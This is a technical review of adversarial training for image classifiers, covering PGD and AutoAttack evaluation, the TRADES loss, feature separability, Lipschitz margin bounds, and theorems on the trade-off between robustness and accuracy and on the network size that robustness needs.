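# Feature separability, network capacity and the robustness trade-off in adversarial training

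## Adversarial training, separable features and network capacity

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone makes a small change to the image that is meant to cause an error. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on such images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that read 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly, and a simple one-step attack on the same digits cut that to 6.4%. Adversarial training restores much of the lost accuracy by attacking the training images anew at every step and training the network on the altered images.

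Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images (clean accuracy). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) was 45.8%.

Robust models have remained less accurate on clean images since 2017. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.47 points.

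Small networks tend to lose more clean accuracy when trained for robustness. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that researchers often use as a small test case, gets 93.02% on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's reference table. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares two established robust training methods on a close variant of that network and reports clean accuracy of 81% to 82% and robust accuracy of 49% to 50%. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection, a far larger network, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier of any design. The large model also uses a different training method, so size does not explain the whole difference. Very small networks can lose nearly all their accuracy, as the smallest ones of Mądry and colleagues did when they ended up giving every image the same label.

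One explanation for this is that adversarial training leaves the classes poorly separated in the network's internal features. Another is that a robust classifier is a more complicated function, which a small network lacks the capacity to represent. Both explanations use terms that need defining first.

### The training objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an image and y its correct label. Mądry and colleagues put the worst nearby image in place of x:

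min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it.

S is usually a box, meaning that the attacker may change every value in the image by up to the perturbation budget ε. Equivalently, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once.

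People usually classify attacked images correctly, but not always. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a test with people and GPT-4 on the 2,629 attacked test images (of 10,000) that a leading robust network got wrong. The study classed 727 of them as invalid test cases. It estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked set at about 90%, assuming people would correctly classify every image the network did. So 100% robust accuracy is probably not a sensible target at this perturbation budget.

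Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. PGD moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases it, and the projection Π then moves any value outside the box back to its edge. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, starting from a random point in the box. They used twenty steps for their hardest test.

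PGD could in principle get stuck at a weak attack. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better on the networks they examined. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, or to networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

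### Why PGD is a poor judge

PGD attacks often make networks look more robust than they are. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. With that loss, when a network gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The scaling changes none of the network's answers, so it adds no robustness, but it lowers PGD's success rate.

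AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that stays the same when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

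Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. One defence, with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, classified 89.48% of images correctly under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone but none under the full set of attacks.

AutoAttack is still the main test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses it alongside a second suite of strong attacks, and its ResNet-18 scores 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 50.44% under the other suite. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test, since a model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. A gain in robust accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence for the explanations discussed here.

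### Clean error and boundary error

A robust failure can come about in two ways. Either the network gets the clean image wrong to begin with, or it gets the clean image right but a decision boundary runs within ε of it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

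Croce and Hein's retests give the accuracies needed to calculate natural and boundary error. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its natural error is 12.86% and its boundary error is 43.10%. The model of Zhang and colleagues, also a wide network, has accuracies of 84.92% and 53.08%, so its errors are 15.08% and 31.84%. Its natural error is about two points higher than that of the first model, and its boundary error is about eleven points lower. In both models, boundary error is much larger than natural error.

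Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with a loss called TRADES, which handles the two errors separately:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the network's output f(x) on the clean image with the label. The second compares its outputs on the clean image and on an attacked copy x′, without using the label. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. On a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy (under PGD) from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The trade-off was least favorable between 1 and 5, where robust accuracy rose six points and clean accuracy fell a little over five.

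### Measuring separability

A classifier of this kind consists of a feature extractor h and a linear layer. The feature extractor turns an image x into a list of p numbers, the features h(x); in a ResNet-18, p is 512. The linear layer then computes a score for each class, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Because the linear layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, h must do any nonlinear transformation needed to make the classes separable.

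Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability*, looked at the features of adversarially trained ResNet-18s and saw classes running into one another. To put numbers on such an impression, take the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Within-class similarity is the average cosine over pairs of images from the same class, and between-class similarity is the average over pairs from different classes. A ratio combines the two:

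(1 − within-class similarity) / (1 − between-class similarity)

A small value means that the classes are tight and far apart. A related ratio divides the variance of features around their own class centre by the variance of the class centres around the overall centre. Unlike the cosine version, it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

Suppose a network has only two features and each class has two images. Class A's images are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Class B's images are at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in the first arrangement and closer to A, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), in the second.

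| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class similarity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Between-class similarity | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Cosine ratio | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Variance ratio | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Distance from the best straight boundary to the nearest point | 0.45 | 0.14 |

A straight line still classifies all four images correctly in the second arrangement, so clean accuracy is 100% in both, but the margin is only about a third as large. An attack that can shift a feature vector by 0.2 can therefore cause a misclassification in the second arrangement but not in the first.

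An attack that can shift the features by 0.5 defeats both. The Lipschitz constant of h, the largest factor by which h can magnify a change in its input, limits how far a change of size ε in the image can move the features. The ratio doesn't measure this constant, so two networks with identical ratios on clean images can differ greatly in robustness. This weakens any argument that infers robustness directly from separability on clean images.

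### How much room do ten classes need?

K class centres are best separated when they form a regular simplex, which is two opposite points for K = 2, an equilateral triangle for K = 3 and a regular tetrahedron for K = 4. To derive this, let the class centres be vectors of length 1, measured from their common centre, with the same cosine c between every pair. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c cannot go below −1/(K − 1). At that limit the vectors sum to zero, so they fit into K − 1 dimensions.

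Ordinary training tends to draw the features of each class towards their centre, and the centres towards the vertices of a simplex. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this pattern in three families of network trained on seven image datasets, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training continued long after the networks had fitted the training images.

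For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the limiting cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and the arrangement takes up nine dimensions. The hundred classes of CIFAR-100 need 99. A ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last layer, so a lack of dimensions there cannot by itself explain what limits the network on CIFAR-10. But this count covers only the class centres. A network may also need to represent wheels, fur, wings and many other features, and its earlier layers have to compute all of them in a way that is robust to the attack.

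### Separation in the input, and capacity

Separation can also be measured between the images themselves, before a network processes them. Data are r-separated when images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. If r is larger than ε, the boxes of radius ε around images of different classes never touch, so some function can correctly classify every image and every point in its box. Where the boxes do overlap, the trade-off remains however large the network is. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the label flips at every step of length ε along a line. The classifier with perfect clean accuracy has a robust error of 100%, while one that always predicts "positive" has an error of 50% on both clean and attacked inputs.

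Separation in the input depends on the data and the perturbation budget, so classes can be separated there but not in the features of a particular trained network, which may lack the capacity to separate them. Mądry and colleagues illustrated this with a drawing of points that a straight line divides easily. When each point becomes a square of half-width ε, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more crooked boundary separates them.

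Capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent, and researchers measure it indirectly. Width is the number of features or filters per layer. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights, and doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples it. Proofs often use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because a line can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle but fails on some labelling of any four. These measures describe what a network could represent, but several of the rival explanations depend on whether training finds it.

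### The competing explanations

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the features of different classes similar and spreads out the features of images in the same class, which hurts both clean and robust accuracy. The capacity account, which *ProARD* (2025) presents as established, is that lightweight networks perform poorly because they are too small to represent the robust function. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability to features that share dimensions, so that changing one also changes another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained toy models drop the features whose overlap is most harmful. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) focuses instead on the balance between features shared by several classes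 and features specific to one class.

Other explanations involve the training procedure or the data. According to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), good robust solutions often exist for small networks, but training at a constant ε fails to find them. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) points to an adversary too harsh for the network, since the same small network did not collapse with a milder one. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) points to too few training examples. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) calculates the minimum error that any classifier, however large, must have for a given dataset and attack budget.

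## What proofs say about separated classes

If poorly separated features make a network fragile, moving the classes further apart should make it more robust. A short proof shows when this works, which depends on the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant.

### From feature distance to a safe radius

Write the linear layer's score for class i as s_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i, where w_i are the output weights and b_i the constant. If the network predicts class y, the lead of y over another class j is

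s_y(x) − s_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · h(x) + b_y − b_j

An attacker who adds δ to the image changes this lead by (w_y − w_j) · (h(x + δ) − h(x)). A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the features move by at most L‖δ‖ if h has Lipschitz constant L. The lead therefore shrinks by at most L · ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖δ‖, and class j cannot overtake class y as long as

‖δ‖ < (s_y(x) − s_j(x)) / (L · ‖w_y − w_j‖)

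The prediction is safe within the smallest of these radii over all the other classes. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) give the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, using Euclidean lengths throughout.

Suppose there are two features, L is 2, and the constants b_i are zero. The output weights are (3, 0) for class A, (0, 4) for B and (2, 0) for C. An image with features (2, 0.5) scores 6 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, so the network predicts A.

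| | Lead of A | Length of the weight difference | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over B | 4 | 5 | 4 / (2 × 5) = 0.4 |
| Over C | 2 | 1 | 2 / (2 × 1) = 1.0 |

C is the runner-up, but B sets the limit of 0.4 because the same movement of the features can change the lead over B five times as much as it can change the lead over C.

Doubling every feature puts the classes twice as far apart and raises the leads to 8 and 4. But the feature extractor also magnifies every change in the image twice as much, so L is now 4. The radii are still 0.4 and 1.0, and the network is exactly as robust as before. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument in reverse. Dividing all the scores of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1, the same answers and the same robustness.

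So separation helps only relative to L. A training method that increases the distance between classes may only have rescaled the features. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that ordinary losses such as cross-entropy increase the lead in the scores without necessarily moving the decision boundary away from the image. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a large lead is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

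The formula also can't show that a network is fragile. L is a worst case over all images and directions, and the usual bound on it, the product of the layers' constants, is far too high. For one ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The smallest successful attacks they found were roughly 80 times the radius they could guarantee.

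The choice of norm also matters. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 allows a change of up to 8/255 in each of an image's 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a Euclidean radius must be at least that large to cover the budget. Work on networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant commonly uses a much smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) does.

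### Separated images allow a robust classifier

The data determine whether any classifier can combine large leads with a small L. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs of animals in a few broad classes). They used the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

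| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

All four datasets are therefore r-separated with an r larger than ε. The SVHN figure leaves out three images, out of 73,257 in the training set, that were noisy or had contradictory labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a handful of duplicates and noisy images.

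Yang and colleagues then proved that for r-separated data, there is always a classifier that correctly labels every image and every point within r of it. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10, a clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. By the triangle inequality, changing the image by 0.031 changes each of these distances by at most 0.031, so its own class is then at most 0.031 away and every other class at least 0.181 away. The label therefore stays correct, as it does for any change smaller than 0.106.

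The earlier trade-off between lead and Lipschitz constant also applies here. Dividing the distances by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r and a lead of at least 2. Moving an input by a distance r changes each score by at most 1, so the lead cannot disappear before that distance.

However, the condition is easy to meet. Two CIFAR-10 images count as well separated if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by enough. Images of random noise with random labels would meet it, and for them the distance classifier is only a lookup table. So the theorem rules out one obstacle, that the classes are too close together to tell apart under attack, but leaves open whether a network could learn an accurate and robust classifier from examples.

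### How far trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues also trained networks in several ways and estimated how steep they are near the test images. Their measure is the largest change in the outputs per unit of change in the image that a gradient search could find within the budget, averaged over the images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack:

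| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation (a penalty on steep slopes) | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, the loss of Zhang and colleagues, with a high weight on robustness | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

The most robust network is also the least steep, which is consistent with the formula. But gradient regularisation produced a network with almost as little steepness as adversarial training did, and only half the robust accuracy. Low steepness isn't enough for robustness if the leads are also small.

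The adversarially trained network did much worse on new images, with a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 43.5% on test images. The high training accuracy means the network does not obviously lack capacity for those images, though a much smaller network might. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training to discourage memorisation, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% but did not help adversarial training. These results come from old models and a weak attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison does much better but is still far from the perfect classifier in the theorem.

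### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where η is small.

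With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, a third of the signal, so the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak features to be more accurate than that.

An attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

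Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, while the strong feature is wrong on 5%. So the classifier must follow the weak features instead of the strong one on at least four-fifths of that 5%. The attack creates the same conflict on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, which is now a mistake. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of that 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

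For the general bound, let α be the classifier's clean error rate when the strong feature is right and β its clean error rate when the strong feature is wrong. An attacked input looks like a clean input of the other class, so the classifier gets it right only when it would have got that clean input wrong. This gives

clean error = pα + (1 − p)β

accuracy under this attack = pβ + (1 − p)α

Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives p²α/(1 − p) + pβ. Because p is at least one half, this is at least as large as the second line. A classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most

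δp / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%, as in the count above. It rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier can reach this last limit by using the strong feature alone.

The bound holds for every classifier, so neither a larger network nor more data would help. For linear classifiers and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both. Here robustness requires losing clean accuracy, so the loss is not a defect of the training method.

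### Why both theorems can hold

The theorem of Yang and colleagues requires classes that stay separated under attack. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this requirement. Its Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the classes overlap even before an attack, and a shift of 2η moves the weak features of one class onto those of the other. The two results are consistent, and the dispute is about which case real images resemble.

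Yang and colleagues argue that their distances show the classes are separated, and that the trade-off is therefore not intrinsic to image classification. I don't think the distances are strong enough evidence for this, as a calculation with the other distribution shows.

In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with the 10,000 weak features used above, any two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because there are so many noisy features. The attacker's budget is 0.06. By the measure used for the image datasets, this sample has more than 30 times the separation it needs, and a lookup table would be perfectly accurate and robust on it, but no classifier can be both on fresh inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample don't prove separation for the whole distribution, and they point to their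 test images as further support. But test inputs from the Tsipras distribution would pass the same separation check.

Human vision is better evidence because, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attack budgets are meant to keep changes imperceptible, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Both can be partly right, since the estimate of about 90% human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images allows for some unavoidable loss but is well above the 75% reached by the best model in Bunzel's comparison.

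### A trade-off from too little data

A trade-off can also appear when an accurate and robust function exists and the model can represent it. Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for noiseless linear regression, where the learner chooses the smallest weights (in Euclidean length) that fit the training data exactly.

In their example, the inputs have three coordinates, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit this point are (0, 0, 1), which are wrong by 1 in the first coordinate and right in the other two. Now suppose the point (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct label, 1. The first two weights must then sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 each. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.

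The effect on the test error depends on how much each coordinate varies in the data. If the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, even though the extra data are correct. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled points, in directions the attacker chooses, and can increase the error in the same way. The problem disappears once the training points cover every direction, because the data then determine all the weights.

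On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrows as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite trend, in which adversarial training could improve clean accuracy with very few images, most clearly on MNIST, but began to hurt it with more. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent theoretical work by Min and others in which the gap first widens with more data and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong.

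If missing data cause the trade-off, extra images should reduce it without any change to the network. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training. They trained an ordinary network, used it to label 500,000 unlabelled images, and ran adversarial training on these together with the original labelled images. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that robust self-training never increases the clean error and lowers the robust error to match it.

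On CIFAR-10, extra training images raised an adversarially trained wide network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. They also raised clean accuracy under ordinary training, to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two methods shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. Since the network stayed the same size, a lack of capacity cannot explain that 3.3-point reduction. The result does not show what limits a small network, for which capacity may be a tighter limit than data.

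### Existence, learning and size

A robust classifier can exist even when no training method can find it. Prach and Lampert proved that for every training-set size n, there is a family of problems where this happens. Each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple method learns a classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family.

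For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their construction needs only 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last feature reveals the label, but its value is so small that an attacker can set it to zero. The learner must then rely on the rule, but the training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, so the learner can only guess the labels of the rest.

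These classes are well separated, since two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first 22 features. The theorem of Yang and colleagues therefore applies, but its robust classifier is a table of 4.2 million entries, and 50,000 examples are too few to fill it in.

Real images are surely more regular than this. Prach and Lampert also proved an upper limit on the data needed. When a classifier with ℓ∞ margin δ exists, 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to average 99% robust accuracy at half that margin, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with a separation of 0.106 and 3,072 input values, the limit is 37 × 10^3072 images. A method that exploits the structure of images should need far fewer, but separation alone does not guarantee that fewer will be enough.

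The proofs also don't cover network size. The distance classifier of Yang and colleagues compares its input with every member of every class, and their theorem puts no upper bound on the network size needed to compute those distances. They built proof-of-concept networks for some of the datasets, which shows that some network is large enough for those. To address whether a ResNet-18 is large enough, we need lower bounds on the size of robust networks for separated data.

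## What proofs say about the size a robust network needs

Several theorems give a minimum size for a robust network. Fitting the training images robustly takes a moderate number of parameters, but classifying new images robustly can take a number that grows exponentially with the number of input values. For comparison, a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the wide networks that researchers usually train on CIFAR-10 have about 46 million.

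### Fitting the training images

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, compared the VC dimension a family of classifiers needs to fit n points with and without robustness. The points can lie anywhere in d dimensions, as long as they are more than 2r apart in Euclidean distance, and each can have either of two labels. For plain fitting, the family must contain, for every such choice of points and labels, a classifier that labels all n points correctly. For robust fitting, that classifier must also give each point's label everywhere within distance r of it.

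Plain fitting requires a VC dimension of at least n. This bound is nearly tight, because a four-layer network can fit the data with a VC dimension of order n log n. Robust fitting requires a VC dimension of at least nd/2.

The proof constructs nd/2 points that any robustly fitting family can label in every possible way. It places n/2 centres along a line, 6r apart, and puts d points around each centre, each a tiny step away along a different coordinate axis. However the points of one cluster are labelled +1 or −1, the flat boundary through the centre, perpendicular to the vector of labels (y₁, …, y_d), separates the positive points from the negative ones. A ball of radius r fits on each side and contains all the points there, because the cluster is so small that the ball's surface is almost flat across it. With two balls per cluster, there are n balls, and none overlap. A family that can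 robustly fit any n points can give these balls any labels, so it can also label the nd/2 points in every way.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each. Fitting them robustly requires a VC dimension of at least 76.8 million, compared with 50,000 for plain fitting. But a deep network's VC dimension can be much larger than its parameter count. With W weights in H layers, it can be of order H · W · log W, which is more than 3 billion for a ResNet-18, ignoring the constant. The bound therefore doesn't show that a ResNet-18 is too small. The bound also applies to a family of networks that can fit every arrangement of well-separated points with every labelling, and CIFAR-10 is only one arrangement with one labelling.

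Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network, whose units output either their input or zero, can reach 100% robust training accuracy with about Nd weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training points and d is the input dimension. The result assumes two r-separated classes and an attack radius below r/2. The CIFAR-10 images meet the separation condition, with r = 0.106 and an attack radius of 0.031.

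Their lower bound is of order √(Nd). Gao and colleagues' bound also gives roughly √(Nd), because the VC dimension of a very deep network can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of weights. For CIFAR-10, the two limits are about 12,000 weights (√(Nd)) and 154 million weights (Nd), and a ResNet-18 falls between them.

These bounds concern whether a suitable network exists. Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training can find one if the network is wide enough. The width needed to get close to the best robust training loss available near the starting weights is polynomial in the depth and the number of input values. But the width needed to guarantee a good solution there can be exponential in d. The result also covers only the attack used in training, and Gao and colleagues regard this part of their theory as qualitative guidance.

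### Fitting them smoothly

A network can fit every training image robustly and still be very steep between images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a minimum for the Lipschitz constant. Their law covers a model with p parameters and one output, fitted to n random examples with d input values. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ². With high probability, any version of the model whose mean squared training error is below σ² by a margin m satisfies

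Lipschitz constant ≥ C · (m/σ) · √(nd/p)

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. Even the true function has a training error of about σ², so a model with a lower error has memorised some of the noise.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and labels of +1 or −1 chosen at random. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function that isn't steep is nearly constant over almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. The function therefore can't be near +1 and near −1 on large shares of the inputs, and the rarer value has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n labels equal the rarer value, so the chance of fitting them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the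 law.

A simple construction nearly reaches this bound. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost always at least 1 apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of the right height on each training point. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, the model can first project the points down to p/n dimensions, which is 220 for a ResNet-18. The projection moves the points closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper.

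For CIFAR-10, with the constants left out, the law gives these values:

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 |
| 11 million (ResNet-18) | 3.7 |
| 46 million (wide network) | 1.8 |
| 154 million | 1.0 |

A minimum L of 3.7 does not prevent a ResNet-18 from being robust. The law assumes inputs of roughly unit size, so the images must be rescaled to give the space of all possible images a diameter of 1. This shrinks the usual attack from a Euclidean length of 1.74 to 0.031. An attack of that length can change the output of a model with L = 3.7 by at most 0.12, while a correct output of 1 must change by 1 to reach zero. The law becomes an obstacle only when it forces L above 32, which happens for models with fewer than about 150,000 parameters.

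Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, generalize this argument. If inputs are spread over a unit sphere, an attack much longer than 1/√d defeats every model, so only attacks of about that length or shorter are worth defending against. A Lipschitz constant of order √d is small enough against those attacks, and the law then requires about n parameters instead of nd.

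The factors left out of the table weaken the bound further. One is the ratio m/σ, which is at most 1. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke obtain √(nd/(Dp)), again without logarithmic factors. The extra factor of 1/√D lowers the ResNet-18 figure from 3.7 to 0.9, but it mostly disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate.

### Do images meet the law's assumptions?

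The law applies only when labels are noisy, because without noise the model might represent a smooth function that is always correct. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the clean test error of a good ordinary model as the noise. On CIFAR-10 that would be a few percent, which is far too little for their theorem to apply as stated.

In the simplest case, the theorem requires n · m² to be at least 10,000 · log(8/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Since m cannot exceed 1, a 5% probability of failure requires at least 50,750 training images, slightly more than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law with a milder requirement of 4,096 · log(16/δ). With 50,000 images and the same probability of failure, m must be at least 0.69. In a two-class problem, the noise is that large only if random errors have flipped at least 22%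 of the labels. The law may well hold with much less noise, but these proofs don't show that it does.

The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry. Gaussian distributions, spheres and cubes satisfy it, and the theorem allows mixtures of such distributions. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy it. If images lie near a surface of lower dimension, Bubeck and Sellke expect an "effective dimension" to replace d. If that effective dimension were below 220, the figure for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would be less than 1.

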